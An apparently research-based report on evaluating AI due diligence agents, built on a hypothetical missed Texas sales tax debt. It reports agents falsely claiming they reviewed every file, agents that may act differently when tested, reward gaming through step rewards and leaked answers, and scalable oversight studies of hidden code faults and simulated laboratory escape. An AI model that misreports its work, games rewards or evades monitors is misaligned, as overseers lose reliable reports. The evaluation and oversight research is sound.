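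This requires a record of the probabilities and of everything that influenced the choice. The old agent must also have sometimes done what the new one would do. If it never compared the two documents, no weighting can show what would have happened if it had.

The weights become extreme in long tasks because they multiply with each action. Suppose the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to take each of the 5,000 actions in a logged review. The weight for the whole review is 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, so that one review would outweigh all the others. The method can work for one narrow decision, such as whether to compare two documents, but not for a complete review.

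Testing a system by replaying old logs also favours imitation of past decisions. Corcoll and colleagues used their explanations to train a recommender for a streaming service, then tested it on logged recommendations. It matched the service's own recommendation 3.75 times as often as the baseline did. Any other recommendation counted as a miss, however good, because nobody knew how the listener would have responded to it.

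Due diligence has a big advantage here, because Tolland owed $2.56 million at closing whatever the agent did, whereas a listener's response depends on what the service recommends. Once Texas has sent its bill, the firm can give the saved data room to any new model and check whether the model's report names the debt. The firm needs only the documents as they stood before closing and someone to confirm that they disclosed the problem, not the old model's probabilities or log.

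The resulting answer key is incomplete because it lists only the problems that have surfaced. If the new agent also reports unpaid overtime, and nobody has ever sued Tolland over it, a scoring rule that penalizes every finding missing from the key would count a correct finding as a false alarm. The firm should leave such findings unscored unless someone checks them.

### What these methods could do with the Texas bill

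When the assessment arrives in month 26, the law firm has only a figure of $4.9 million and a log of 5,000 actions. It first has to establish whether the agent missed the issue or the seller failed to disclose it. If the seller had withheld the spreadsheet and the invoice, a credit assignment method would search for a mistake among actions that were all reasonable. In one of their recommendation experiments, Corcoll and colleagues left the reward at the final step if the explaining model found no valid cause. If a law firm copied this rule, the penalty would fall on the agent's final step, which was finishing the report.

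The methods are quite powerful if the documents did disclose the debt, because a single late bill then lets the firm score many new attempts. The firm can run its current agent on the old data room a hundred times and score the reports the same day. RUDDER or an explaining model can identify where the failed attempts went wrong, and restarts can check the diagnosis.

A hundred attempts at the same data room still train the agent on only one problem. It may learn the general habit of comparing sales with permits, or only that companies selling to Texas restaurants owe sales tax. To teach the general habit, the firm needs many data rooms with different problems. Real outcomes supply only a few each year, and none for errors that never surface.

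The best argument for this research is therefore that training doesn't have to wait for real outcomes. Developers can plant problems in artificial data rooms and use step-level credit to teach an agent to compare documents that each look harmless. HCAPO's gain of almost 14 percentage points on ALFWorld and the doubled score in Crafter suggest that this would work considerably better than a single score at the end of the task. If the skill carries over to real companies, the agent would miss fewer liabilities from its first day of use, including some that no auditor would have found. But these methods improve an agent only at finding the kinds of problem that developers thought to plant, and the credit assignment results don't show how closely those problems resemble the ones that real reviews miss.

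## Tests with known answers: benchmarks, planted defects and old deals

A law firm that already knows what is in a set of documents can score an agent's review of them the same day. The answer key can come from lawyers who marked up real contracts, testers who hid problems in the files, or old deals whose problems have since surfaced. The most useful measure is recall, the share of the issues in the documents that the review finds. Agents have fairly good recall on single contracts but much worse recall on document sets the size of a data room. It is less certain how well either result predicts recall on a live deal.

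### What 41 correct answers can prove

LEXI, the German system that sorts data rooms into 14 review areas, has a small published test on real deals. LEXI works in three stages. First, a language model assigns each document one of 72 types, and a lawyer confirms or corrects the choice. The type determines a list of questions, such as which law governs a contract. Second, the model answers each question with a quotation and page number, or marks the information as not found, and a lawyer reviews the answers. Third, LEXI drafts the report using only the reviewed answers.

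Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting on 76 documents from one deal and 73 from another. Their best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, ranked the right type first for 98.1% of documents in the first deal and 95.2% in the second, which means one or two errors in the first and three or four in the second. A document with the wrong type gets the wrong questions unless the lawyer notices.

An expert then compared 41 of the extracted answers with a reference set, and all 41 matched. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 7%, because a system with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting 41 answers in a row right (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). A firm would need 299 correct answers and no errors to bring the bound down to 1%. The 41 answers also came from two different models, so the bound for either one alone is higher. Hübers and colleagues say that the sample is too small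 for a robust estimate, and they have not formally tested the report stage.

A bigger test of the same design still wouldn't catch the Tolland error, because LEXI's questions are applied to one document at a time. It could correctly extract Texas sales from the spreadsheet and four states from the permit list, score two out of two, and still leave the debt out of the report. The developers list linking evidence across documents as future work.

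### Finding clauses in one contract

Much of the research on contract review uses CUAD, a set of 510 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked 41 types of clause, including change of control. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on the 102 contracts in CUAD's test set. For each contract and clause type, the model had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause", which was the correct answer in about 70% of cases.

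When the contract did contain the clause, the false "no related clause" rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for two versions of GPT-4.1. It reached 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model. A low rate can also come from a poor model. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, had a rate of zero, but its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of findings that are correct), was only 0.19 out of a possible 1. It had presumably copied out something for almost every question.

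It is therefore better to count both kinds of error, as Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, did for four models on all 510 contracts:

| Model | Real clauses the model called absent | Absent clauses the model claimed to find |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% |

Across the four models, the fewer clauses a model missed, the more it invented. Llama had the best overall accuracy because most clause types are absent from most contracts, so a model that rarely invents clauses scores well. But a buyer would probably prefer Gemini's errors, since the seller will quickly point out an invented clause.

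The averages hide large differences between clause types. In ContractEval, GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of about 0.9 for governing law clauses and close to zero for uncapped liability clauses, which can cost a buyer far more. Results for a single type are also often unreliable. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, found that only nine of the 41 types have at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without it. Even a model that found the clause in all 30 contracts could have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

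MAUD, a related dataset, covers 152 agreements for buying public companies. Its answer key consists of lawyers' answers to 92 questions about deal terms and, according to *Thomson* (2026), follows an American Bar Association study of such terms. Harvey says that when it uses MAUD, it gives the model the relevant excerpt and a multiple-choice question. A high score shows that the model can interpret a difficult clause, but the test doesn't measure whether it would have found the clause.

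### From single contracts to whole data rooms

In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) turned ten datasets, including CUAD's clauses, into collections of thousands of items and told agents to find every item with a given property. When an agent got only 100 items to judge, its average F1 was 93% to 94%, but on the large collections the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4%.

Part of that gap arises because half of the 100 items were relevant, compared with about 5% of the large collections, and an agent has more chances to raise false alarms when nearly everything is irrelevant. But recall was also poor, at 81.9% for Opus and 62.8% and 69.6% for two agents built on OpenAI models. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the collections from a tenth of their full size to full size, recall fell from 80% to 48% for one OpenAI agent and from 84% to 53% for the other.

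The OpenAI agents mostly wrote search patterns and used 6% to 8% as many tokens as the collections contained. Opus gave the reading to sub-agents and used more than two and a half times as many tokens as the collections contained. A simple program that made a much weaker model read every item reached 80.8% recall, almost matching Opus with fewer tokens. For problems visible in a single document, a cheap model that reads everything may be as good as an expensive one that decides what to read.

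A smaller experiment supports this. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about an artificial financial data room, first with only the necessary files and then with the whole room. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points. The exact figures deserve some caution because Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions depended on the automatic grader. Each question also specified what to look for, an advantage that due diligence agents lack.

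The test closest to real due diligence is in Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, which used 50 artificial data rooms of up to 5,000 documents each. Seven models working alone met an average of 23.3% of the grading criteria, and none read more than 1% of any data room. When a root agent divided the documents among sub-agents and combined their findings, the average rose to 62.4% and most runs covered nearly all the text. Changing the root model moved the score by about 38 points, compared with about 8 for changing the sub-agents, so dividing up the work and assembling the results seem to be the hard part.

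These percentages measure the points an agent earned, not its recall, which is the share of planted issues it found. One of the data rooms has 571 criteria, and Pereyra says a typical room contains dozens of planted issues, so many criteria must concern details such as citations, amounts and next steps. An agent could name most of the issues and still lose a third of the points, and another could score higher while naming fewer issues.

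Newer models do far better when there is less to search. On Harvey's shorter legal tasks, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria, but met all of them on only 27.1% of the tasks. If each task had 50 criteria and failures were independent, only about 15% of the tasks would be perfect, so the failures must cluster to some extent. The lower figure is more worrying for a buyer, because a single unmet criterion may concern an expensive liability.

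The answer keys contain mistakes too. For the current version of that test, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major faults in 25.7% of the tasks in 168 benchmarks, and in 38.4% of the professional ones. A firm should have a lawyer check a sample of the supposed misses before it blames the agent.

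### Planted defects

A firm can also make its own test by planting defects in a set of documents. If it plants 50 and the agent finds 45, the agent's estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. Near the low end of that interval, the agent would miss one issue in five. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 385 planted defects.

The test would need more defects if they share a folder. An agent that never opens the folder misses all of them, so ten defects there provide little more information than one. Spreading 50 defects across 25 data rooms makes a better test than putting them all in one room.

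Each defect needs checking before the test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a model reports the defect when it sees only the relevant files, that it stops reporting it once they remove the problem, and that every one of those files is necessary to detect it. For a planted version of Tolland's debt, the last check would show whether the agent has to compare the spreadsheet with the permits or could find the answer in an email.

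Their experiment also found that agents rarely reported a defect unless they had seen all the evidence for it. Twelve models reviewed software projects, mathematical proofs and planning documents. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had reached the model, and 1.8% when some of it had not. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in about half of those runs they claimed to have reviewed everything. The runs with these false claims missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs that opened every file. The firm should therefore use the software's log, not the agent's own account, to determine which files the agent read.

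Whether planted defects resemble real ones is a harder question. Suppose the 50 defects and the real issues in the firm's deals divide as follows:

| Kind of defect | Planted | Found | Assumed share of real issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 30 | 30 | 30% |
| Missing document | 10 | 9 | 20% |
| Visible only by comparing documents | 10 | 6 | 50% |

The agent's recall is 90% on the test but would be 78% on real deals, even if every planted defect were perfectly realistic, because the mix of defect kinds is different. Nobody has published how common each kind is in real deals, so the firm should report recall separately for each kind, although ten defects of a kind give only a rough estimate.

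Artificial documents are also easier to read than real ones. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, describes its synthetic files as free of the scanning faults, broken tables and inconsistent drafting found in real files. Testers can avoid this problem by planting defects in copies of real data rooms. To imitate Tolland, a tester could take a company with permits in every state where it sells and delete one permit from the list. The copy keeps the untidiness of the original, but it also keeps any real problems that the first reviewers missed, so a lawyer has to check any unexpected findings.

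An agent may also detect that it is being tested and work more carefully than usual. An invented company with a dozen serious liabilities and no trace on the internet could reveal the test. Smyth and colleagues call such detection a major threat to current safety tests, so they kept their instructions neutral. They note that if agents misreport more when they detect no sign of being observed, the true rates of misreporting are higher than the measured ones. A firm can look for signs of this problem by comparing logs from tests and live deals. If the agent opens 95% of the files in tests and 60% in live deals of similar size, the tests overstate its recall in live deals.

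### Sampling what the agent passed over

In lawsuits with huge numbers of documents, software often sets aside those it rates as irrelevant, and lawyers read a random sample of that pile to estimate what it missed. A buyer can do the same before closing, while it can still change the price.

Suppose the agent's report cites 100 of Tolland's 4,000 documents as evidence of a problem. Lawyers read 300 of the other 3,900 at random and find three that it should have cited. That 1% rate implies about 39 such documents among the 3,900, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 113. If all 100 citations are sound, the agent found about 72% of the relevant documents. Even if the lawyers had found none in their sample, the 3,900 could still contain almost 40.

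The method suits litigation better than due diligence because a lawsuit usually depends on documents that are relevant on their own. The chance that a sample of 300 includes both the sales spreadsheet and the permit list is about 0.6%. A tax lawyer who drew only the spreadsheet (a chance of about 7%) might think to ask for the permits, but someone told to mark each document as relevant or not would go on to the next one.

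Sampling questions instead of documents avoids this. The firm could keep a list of, say, 60 questions that every review has to answer, such as whether the company collects sales tax wherever it sells. On each deal it picks five at random and has a specialist answer them from the data room without seeing the agent's work. At 120 deals a year, that makes 600 answers. If 12 of them reveal an issue that the agent missed, its miss rate is 2% per question, with an interval of about 1% to 3.5%. The firm would have this estimate within a year, whereas it might wait decades for enough claims to calculate one. The specialists can also miss things, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

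### Comparing two independent reviews

Two complete reviews of the same data room make it possible to estimate how many issues both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 40 real issues, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second review found 24 of the first one's 40, which suggests a recall of 60%. If its 30 issues are 60% of the total, the total is 50:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.

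Together the reviews found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 issues out of an estimated 50, so both missed about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to about 55. Someone also has to remove false alarms before making the estimate. If four of the second review's 30 findings were false, removing them would lower the estimate to about 43.

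The formula works only if issues the first review missed are no harder for the second to find than the others. Two copies of one model badly violate this condition. Suppose a data room contains 60 issues. The model never compares documents across folders, so it has no chance of finding 20 of the issues, and it has a 90% chance of finding each of the other 40. Each copy finds about 36 issues, and about 32 of these appear in both reports, so the formula gives a total of about 40. The two reports together contain nearly all of those 40, so the firm concludes that the reviews missed almost nothing, although they missed about a third of the issues.

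Different models can also miss the same thing. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 21 deal tasks built from anonymised real data, with ten attempts at each task. In one acquisition, moving the closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. In several attempts, models noted that the buyer could choose the date, but the leading models missed the saving in every attempt. This is only one example, but it looks similar to Tolland, where the agent also had the facts and did not connect them.

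A person and an agent make a better pair, provided the person doesn't see the agent's report first. An associate who checks the report against the pages it cites is not doing an independent review. Even an independent human review will tend to find the same obvious issues as the agent and miss some of the same obscure ones. This makes the estimate too low, so the firm should treat it as a minimum.

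### Testing on old deals

Closed deals provide real documents and sometimes real outcomes. In a back-test, a firm runs its current agent on the saved data room of a closed deal. The law firm could do this with Tolland's data room after the Texas bill. Test builders already use old deals. According to AI Engineer, an industry directory, the Westworld Finance Diligence Bench contains 88 problems drawn from anonymised private transactions.

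A back-test is only fair if the agent has no access to what happened after the deal. A model trained in 2026 may report a liability because its training data covered a lawsuit filed in 2024, and an agent with internet access can look the lawsuit up. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, agents in 13 successful attempts had taken their figures from other copies of the material or from the benchmark's own files, and the testers counted those attempts as failures. CUAD has a similar weakness because its contracts and answers have been public since 2021. Tax assessments of private companies are less likely to appear in training data or search results because they rarely make the news.

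The firm can cut off the internet, change the company's name, and prefer deals whose outcomes became known after the model's training ended. It can also ask the model about the company without giving it the documents, to see what it already knows. None of this removes the model's knowledge of later law, such as the 2018 *Wayfair* decision. An agent that reads a data room from 2016 and flags untaxed Texas sales would get credit for a problem that no reviewer at the time could have called a debt.

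Confidentiality limits which deals a firm can use. The documents belong to clients and sellers, and the agreement that gave the firm access to the data room may require it to destroy its copies. Liu and colleagues note that law firms are wary of sending client files to outside servers, so they are interested in open models they can run themselves. Such models were the weakest in ContractEval, but they have improved. In Harvey's data rooms, the open model GLM-5.2 met 65.4% of the criteria when directing smaller open models, slightly above the average for the seven root models. Anonymising the files also helps, as long as it doesn't destroy the evidence. If someone replaces "Texas" with a different invented name in each document, a reviewer can no longer link the spreadsheet to the invoice.

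The deals with known outcomes are also an unusual group. Suppose earlier reviews missed 80 issues in a firm's old deals, and 20 of these have since led to a dispute. The agent finds 18 of those 20 but only 30 of the 60 that haven't, so its recall is 90% on the disputed issues and 60% on all 80. Such a gap would arise if auditors and opposing lawyers mostly find the problems that are easiest to see in the documents. An agent that reports a tax problem in every company would also score well on a test made up entirely of disputed deals.

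It is therefore better to pick old deals at random, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and have a stronger model read them again. Lawyers then check any issues it finds that the original report did not mention. If they confirm missed issues in 12 of 100 deals, the original reviews missed something in at least 12% of the sample. Claims that surface later on the same deals can show how much the second reading missed too.

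Unlike the other tests, this one can also save the client money. If a new model had found Tolland's debt in month 6, the company could have approached the state before the audit opened and started charging Texas customers the tax 20 months before the assessment. Sales in those 20 months added about $1.07 million to the bill. The law firm may be reluctant to look, because it would be giving its client evidence of its own mistake. The buyer doesn't have this conflict, and it owns Tolland's records after closing, so it can have them reread without waiting for the firm to offer.

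## Early substitutes for the late outcome

A partner can grade a due diligence report on the day the agent finishes it. If that grade reliably predicted which reviews had missed something, a law firm could compare and train agents without waiting for tax bills. Statisticians call an early measurement used this way a surrogate. Some surrogates work well, but a grade based on reading the report predicts omissions poorly, and it probably gets worse once an agent trains on it.

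### When an early measure can replace the outcome

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. For due diligence, let *W* be the choice of reviewer (agent or person), *S* the early grade, *X* the features of the deal known in advance, and *Y* whether the review missed a serious issue. The grade is a valid surrogate if

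probability of *Y*, given *S*, *X* and an agent = probability of *Y*, given *S*, *X* and a person.

Once the firm knows the grade and the type of deal, also knowing who did the review must not improve its prediction of the outcome.

If the condition holds, the firm can calculate what Athey and colleagues call a surrogate index, the average outcome of past cases with the same early measures. The firm estimates the index from old deals with known outcomes, applies it to new deals that have only a grade, and compares the average index for agents and people. The method also requires that agents and people get similar deals, which random assignment would ensure, and that a given grade indicates the same risk in the new deals as in the old ones.

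Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside County randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues set aside the late Riverside results and tried to estimate this effect from early records of jobs, earnings and welfare payments. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early records predict later employment.

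| Quarters of early records | Estimate if the early effect lasts | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of records, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. Assuming the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded.

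This result is impressive, but the case was favourable because the first six quarters of employment are a sixth of the outcome the index was predicting. In due diligence, a partner's grade is not part of the tax bill it would be used to predict. Athey and colleagues also needed the nine-year data to show that six quarters were enough and one was far too few. They used those data to check whether taking part in the programme still predicted employment after they accounted for the early records. With one quarter of records, a difference of 5.2 points remained; with six, it was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

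The condition cannot be tested without the late outcomes, and the estimated effect depends heavily on it. When Athey and colleagues dropped the condition but kept the same six quarters of records, the data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects* repeated the exercise on nine long trials in developing countries. The surrogate index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The errors did not depend on how accurately the early measures predicted late outcomes in the older data. Even if a grade predicted misses well among past human reviews, a law firm can't conclude from that alone that the grade is a good surrogate.

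The errors in those trials were small, but nobody designed the job schemes or cash payments to score well on the surrogate, whereas a firm that trains an agent on grades is designing it to do so.

### A better-looking report with the same omissions

Suppose partners grade each report as good or poor, and the firm later learns the true result of every review. An agent that writes clearer reports than people do, and misses the same liabilities, could produce these figures:

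| | Human reviewers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports graded good | 80% | 95% |
| Good reports that missed a serious issue | 5% | 7.4% |
| Poor reports that missed a serious issue | 20% | 20% |
| Miss rate predicted from the grades | 8% | 5.75% |
| True miss rate | 8% | 8% |

The firm learned from its human reviewers that good reports miss something 5% of the time and poor ones 20%. The agent has not reduced misses, but when the firm applies those rates to the agent's grades, it concludes that misses have fallen by 28%. The condition fails in the second row, where a good grade implies a different miss rate for an agent than for a person. The prediction is off by the difference between the agent's and the human reviewers' miss rates within each grade, averaged over the agent's reports, which is 0.95 × 2.4, or about 2.25 percentage points.

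The same error can hide a decline. If the agent's true miss rate were 10%, the partners would give it the same grades, because they can't see what the agent left out.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative. If a company switches to clickbait, it gets the clicks without the purchases. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, should reduce the error. They make the same argument for using several tests to evaluate a school, since a teacher can prepare pupils for one test without teaching them much.

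A law firm could likewise combine the partner's grade with the software's log of which files the agent read. The log would not have caught the Tolland error, though, because the agent opened both the sales spreadsheet and the tax folder and would have scored well for coverage. Having specialists answer a few random questions from the data room, without seeing the agent's work, is a better second measure because it checks directly for omissions.

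Such a measure may even be better than the late outcome, because a specialist who finds the Texas debt in the files before closing shows directly that the agent missed it.

### Do failed audits lead to corrected accounts?

Financial auditing provides the best real-world evidence on grades for this kind of work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects finished audits of public companies. Its inspectors are experienced former auditors who spend about a week on each audit, reading the working papers and questioning the team. They record a deficiency if the auditors did not do enough work to support their opinion. Some companies later correct errors in their published accounts, which accountants call a restatement.

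The comparison with due diligence is fairly close. The inspectors can see the documents, and they look specifically for work that the auditors left out.

*The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* (Aobdia) uses confidential results for 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012. The inspectors found deficiencies in 27% of them. Companies restated the accounts in 15% of the deficient audits and 10% of the others. The difference is statistically significant, but the inspection result is a weak predictor of restatement. Those percentages imply that the inspectors had found no deficiency in about 64% of the audits whose accounts were restated.

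If a surrogate index used these figures, cutting the share of audits graded deficient from 27% to 8% would lower the predicted restatement rate only from 11.4% to 10.4%.

The link is weak for good reasons, most of which also apply to due diligence. A careless audit does no harm if the company's books were already right, just as a careless tax review does no harm if the company owes nothing. Inspectors also look at only some parts of each audit and deliberately choose risky audits. The figures could also exaggerate the link, because Aobdia counts any restatement of that year's accounts, including one announced before the inspection, and an inspector who already knew of an error would probably be stricter.

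Constance, Lennox and Li (2025), in *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and future financial reporting quality*, avoid this timing problem by looking only at misstatements after the inspection report. Deficiencies still predicted misstatements across all of the audit firm's clients. For the four largest firms, the only type of deficiency associated with later misstatements was the auditor's failure to understand the client's accounting procedures or policies. At smaller firms, inadequate testing and poor assessments of whether the client would survive also predicted them.

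This suggests that a partner should grade an agent on how well it understood the business, as well as on whether it completed the usual checks. The Tolland agent checked the tax returns as usual but never asked where the company sold its products. The most predictive deficiency may differ by subject, however. Wang's *PCAOB inspection of audit firms and client financial statement restatements* compared revenue with goodwill (the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the acquired company's identifiable assets). It found that for goodwill, but not for revenue, deficiencies that involved breaking an accounting rule were more closely tied to restatements than other deficiencies were.

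The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. This doesn't contradict Aobdia's 15%, because restatements that result from an inspection are much rarer than restatements of inspected accounts for any reason, and recent audits have had less time for errors to surface. The Center uses the low figure to argue, correctly, that a deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, but the figure doesn't show that the audit work was good.

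Restatements are an incomplete record of errors. In Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*, Williams, then the regulator's chair, warned that some errors come to light only if the company changes auditors, and that "if errors are not uncovered, there is no restatement." A weak correlation between grades and restatements could therefore mean that the grades are poor, or that they are good but many of the errors they point to never surface.

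Other evidence suggests that restatements reflect bad work to some extent. Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* compared fifteen academic measures of audit quality with two sets of grades, one from the regulator and one from the audit firms' own inspections. Restatements were one of only three measures significantly linked to both. *Measuring audit quality* examined 141 enforcement releases and 153 lawsuits and found that restatements predicted each of the six most common alleged failings. This result is partly circular, since a restatement often prompts the lawsuit.

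### Grades that change the work, and graders who change

A grade can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia found that auditors worked harder after inspectors found a deficiency, on the inspected client and on other clients of the same office or partner. The effect would be stronger in a law firm, because a partner who grades a report as poor will send it back. If the second draft includes the debt that the first one missed, the deal never produces a claim, and the poor grade looks like a false alarm. The firm should keep the first draft and its grade, and record what the extra work uncovered.

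Graders' standards can change as well. Inspectors found deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The post argues that the earlier trend pointed to 14% to 17% for 2025, and that the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. Still, using the old link between grades and restatements to forecast from the 2025 grades assumes that the inspectors' standards have not changed.

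Law firms face this problem whenever they change the person or model that grades reports. A firm can check for it with little work by having the new grader regrade 50 old reports without seeing the old grades. If the average grade for those reports changes, the firm should not compare grades given before the switch with grades given after it.

### Rubrics and rewards for steps

Training an agent may take thousands of graded attempts, so each grade has to take little effort to produce. Developers often use a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and have a second model check the report against it. The reward is the share of criteria met, perhaps with extra weight for the important ones. Harvey grades reports on its artificial data rooms against such lists, including the one with 571 criteria.

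When the criteria come from planted issues, the rubric tests for omissions. The grading model doesn't need access to the data room, because a criterion such as "reports that the company owes sales tax in Texas" already contains the answer. But the weights matter a lot. If an agent misses the Texas debt and so fails 10 of 571 equally weighted criteria, its score falls by less than 2%. It could make up the loss by fixing citations elsewhere in the report.

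A live deal has no such answer key, so the firm has to write general criteria. The Tolland report would have earned full marks under the criterion "addresses sales tax". A better criterion is "lists every state where the company sells more than the threshold, next to its permit for that state". An agent that follows it has to make the comparison, and the grading model can check the list if it also gets the spreadsheet. This approach works for any omission the firm can anticipate, but not for problems that nobody thought to write a criterion for.

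Developers can also ease credit assignment by rewarding intermediate steps, such as opening a folder or comparing two documents. However, if an agent is rewarded for each file it opens, its easiest strategy is to open all 4,000 and read as little as possible. The log would then show perfect coverage of files that the agent had barely read. Coverage still seems a natural choice because the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested rarely reported a defect without having seen all the evidence, but those agents were not rewarded for opening files.

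Rewarding a comparison is safer than rewarding an opened file, because the agent has to produce something a grader can check. The agent could still learn to produce many trivial comparisons, so a firm that uses step rewards should test it on newly planted issues and confirm that recall rises along with the step scores.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. Its criticisms can help a human grader or serve as a training reward. Critics are appealing for due diligence because they can read the whole data room, which a partner doesn't have time to do.

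Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran a contest of this kind with computer code. One model hid a fault in a working program, which still had to pass its original tests but give a wrong answer for at least one input. A second model read the complete program, without comments, and decided whether it looked suspicious. Even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot.

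This is encouraging for critics that can see all the material. But the faults were simple, often obvious to a person, confined to one file, and present in the text. A critic that reads only the Tolland report has a much harder task, because every sentence about the four states is accurate.

Finding a fault can also be harder than doing the original task. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) cites a finding that language models often fail to show why a subtly wrong program is wrong, even when they can write a correct one. An agent that can find the Texas debt when it reviews the data room might still approve a colleague's report that omits it. A firm can test for this by deleting one correct finding from each of several reports, giving the critic the reports and the files, and counting how often it restores the missing finding.

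### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not have solved the problem can still pick the right side.

Debate can help expose omissions. An opponent that finds the Texas debt can point out that the report omits it and cite the spreadsheet and the permit list. The judge then has to check two pages instead of 4,000 documents. But the opponent still has to find the debt, and a copy of the same model may stop searching the tax folder just as early as the first agent did.

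Researchers usually evaluate debate by measuring how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is misleading, because a judge can usually be right by simply believing a good model. If an agent misses a serious issue in 5% of deals, an associate who approves every report without reading it is right 95% of the time.

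They propose measuring how much an agent gains by telling the truth:

score difference = log(belief in a true answer) − log(belief in a false one).

If the judge gives a truthful agent a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. For Tolland, an associate who checked only the cited pages might give 0.9 to both a complete report and the one that missed the Texas debt. The difference would then be zero, so training on the associate's approval would not reward the agent for finding the debt.

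Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several oversight methods on 100 primary-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini, a small model, as the judge. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave true answers the largest advantage over false ones. Letting the judge question a single adviser worked worst, and was worse than having the judge answer alone, apparently because the adviser could talk the judge into wrong answers. The experiment was small and the problems were easy, but the result is a reason not to let an associate settle doubts about a report by asking the agent that wrote it.

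### What happens when the gap in ability grows

Engels and colleagues also measured how oversight changes as models become more capable. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of the time. They gave each model one rating for general ability, one for supervising, and one for evading supervision.

More capable judges did better in debates over TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that tempt people into common mistakes, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ability made much difference. The results were less favourable in the code contest, where attackers gained more from general ability than auditors did.

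From lines fitted to these results, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successful supervision when the supervised model is 400 points stronger. They assumed the best possible chain of supervisors, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one:

| Contest | Calculated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a secret opponent in a group) | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
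| Simulated escape from a laboratory | 9.4% |

In a single debate, choosing a side at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. The 10% for code is far worse than the results of the contests the models actually played, so it warrants some caution. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than the exact figures. A firm that keeps the same grading model while upgrading its agent every nine months should expect the grades to become less informative.

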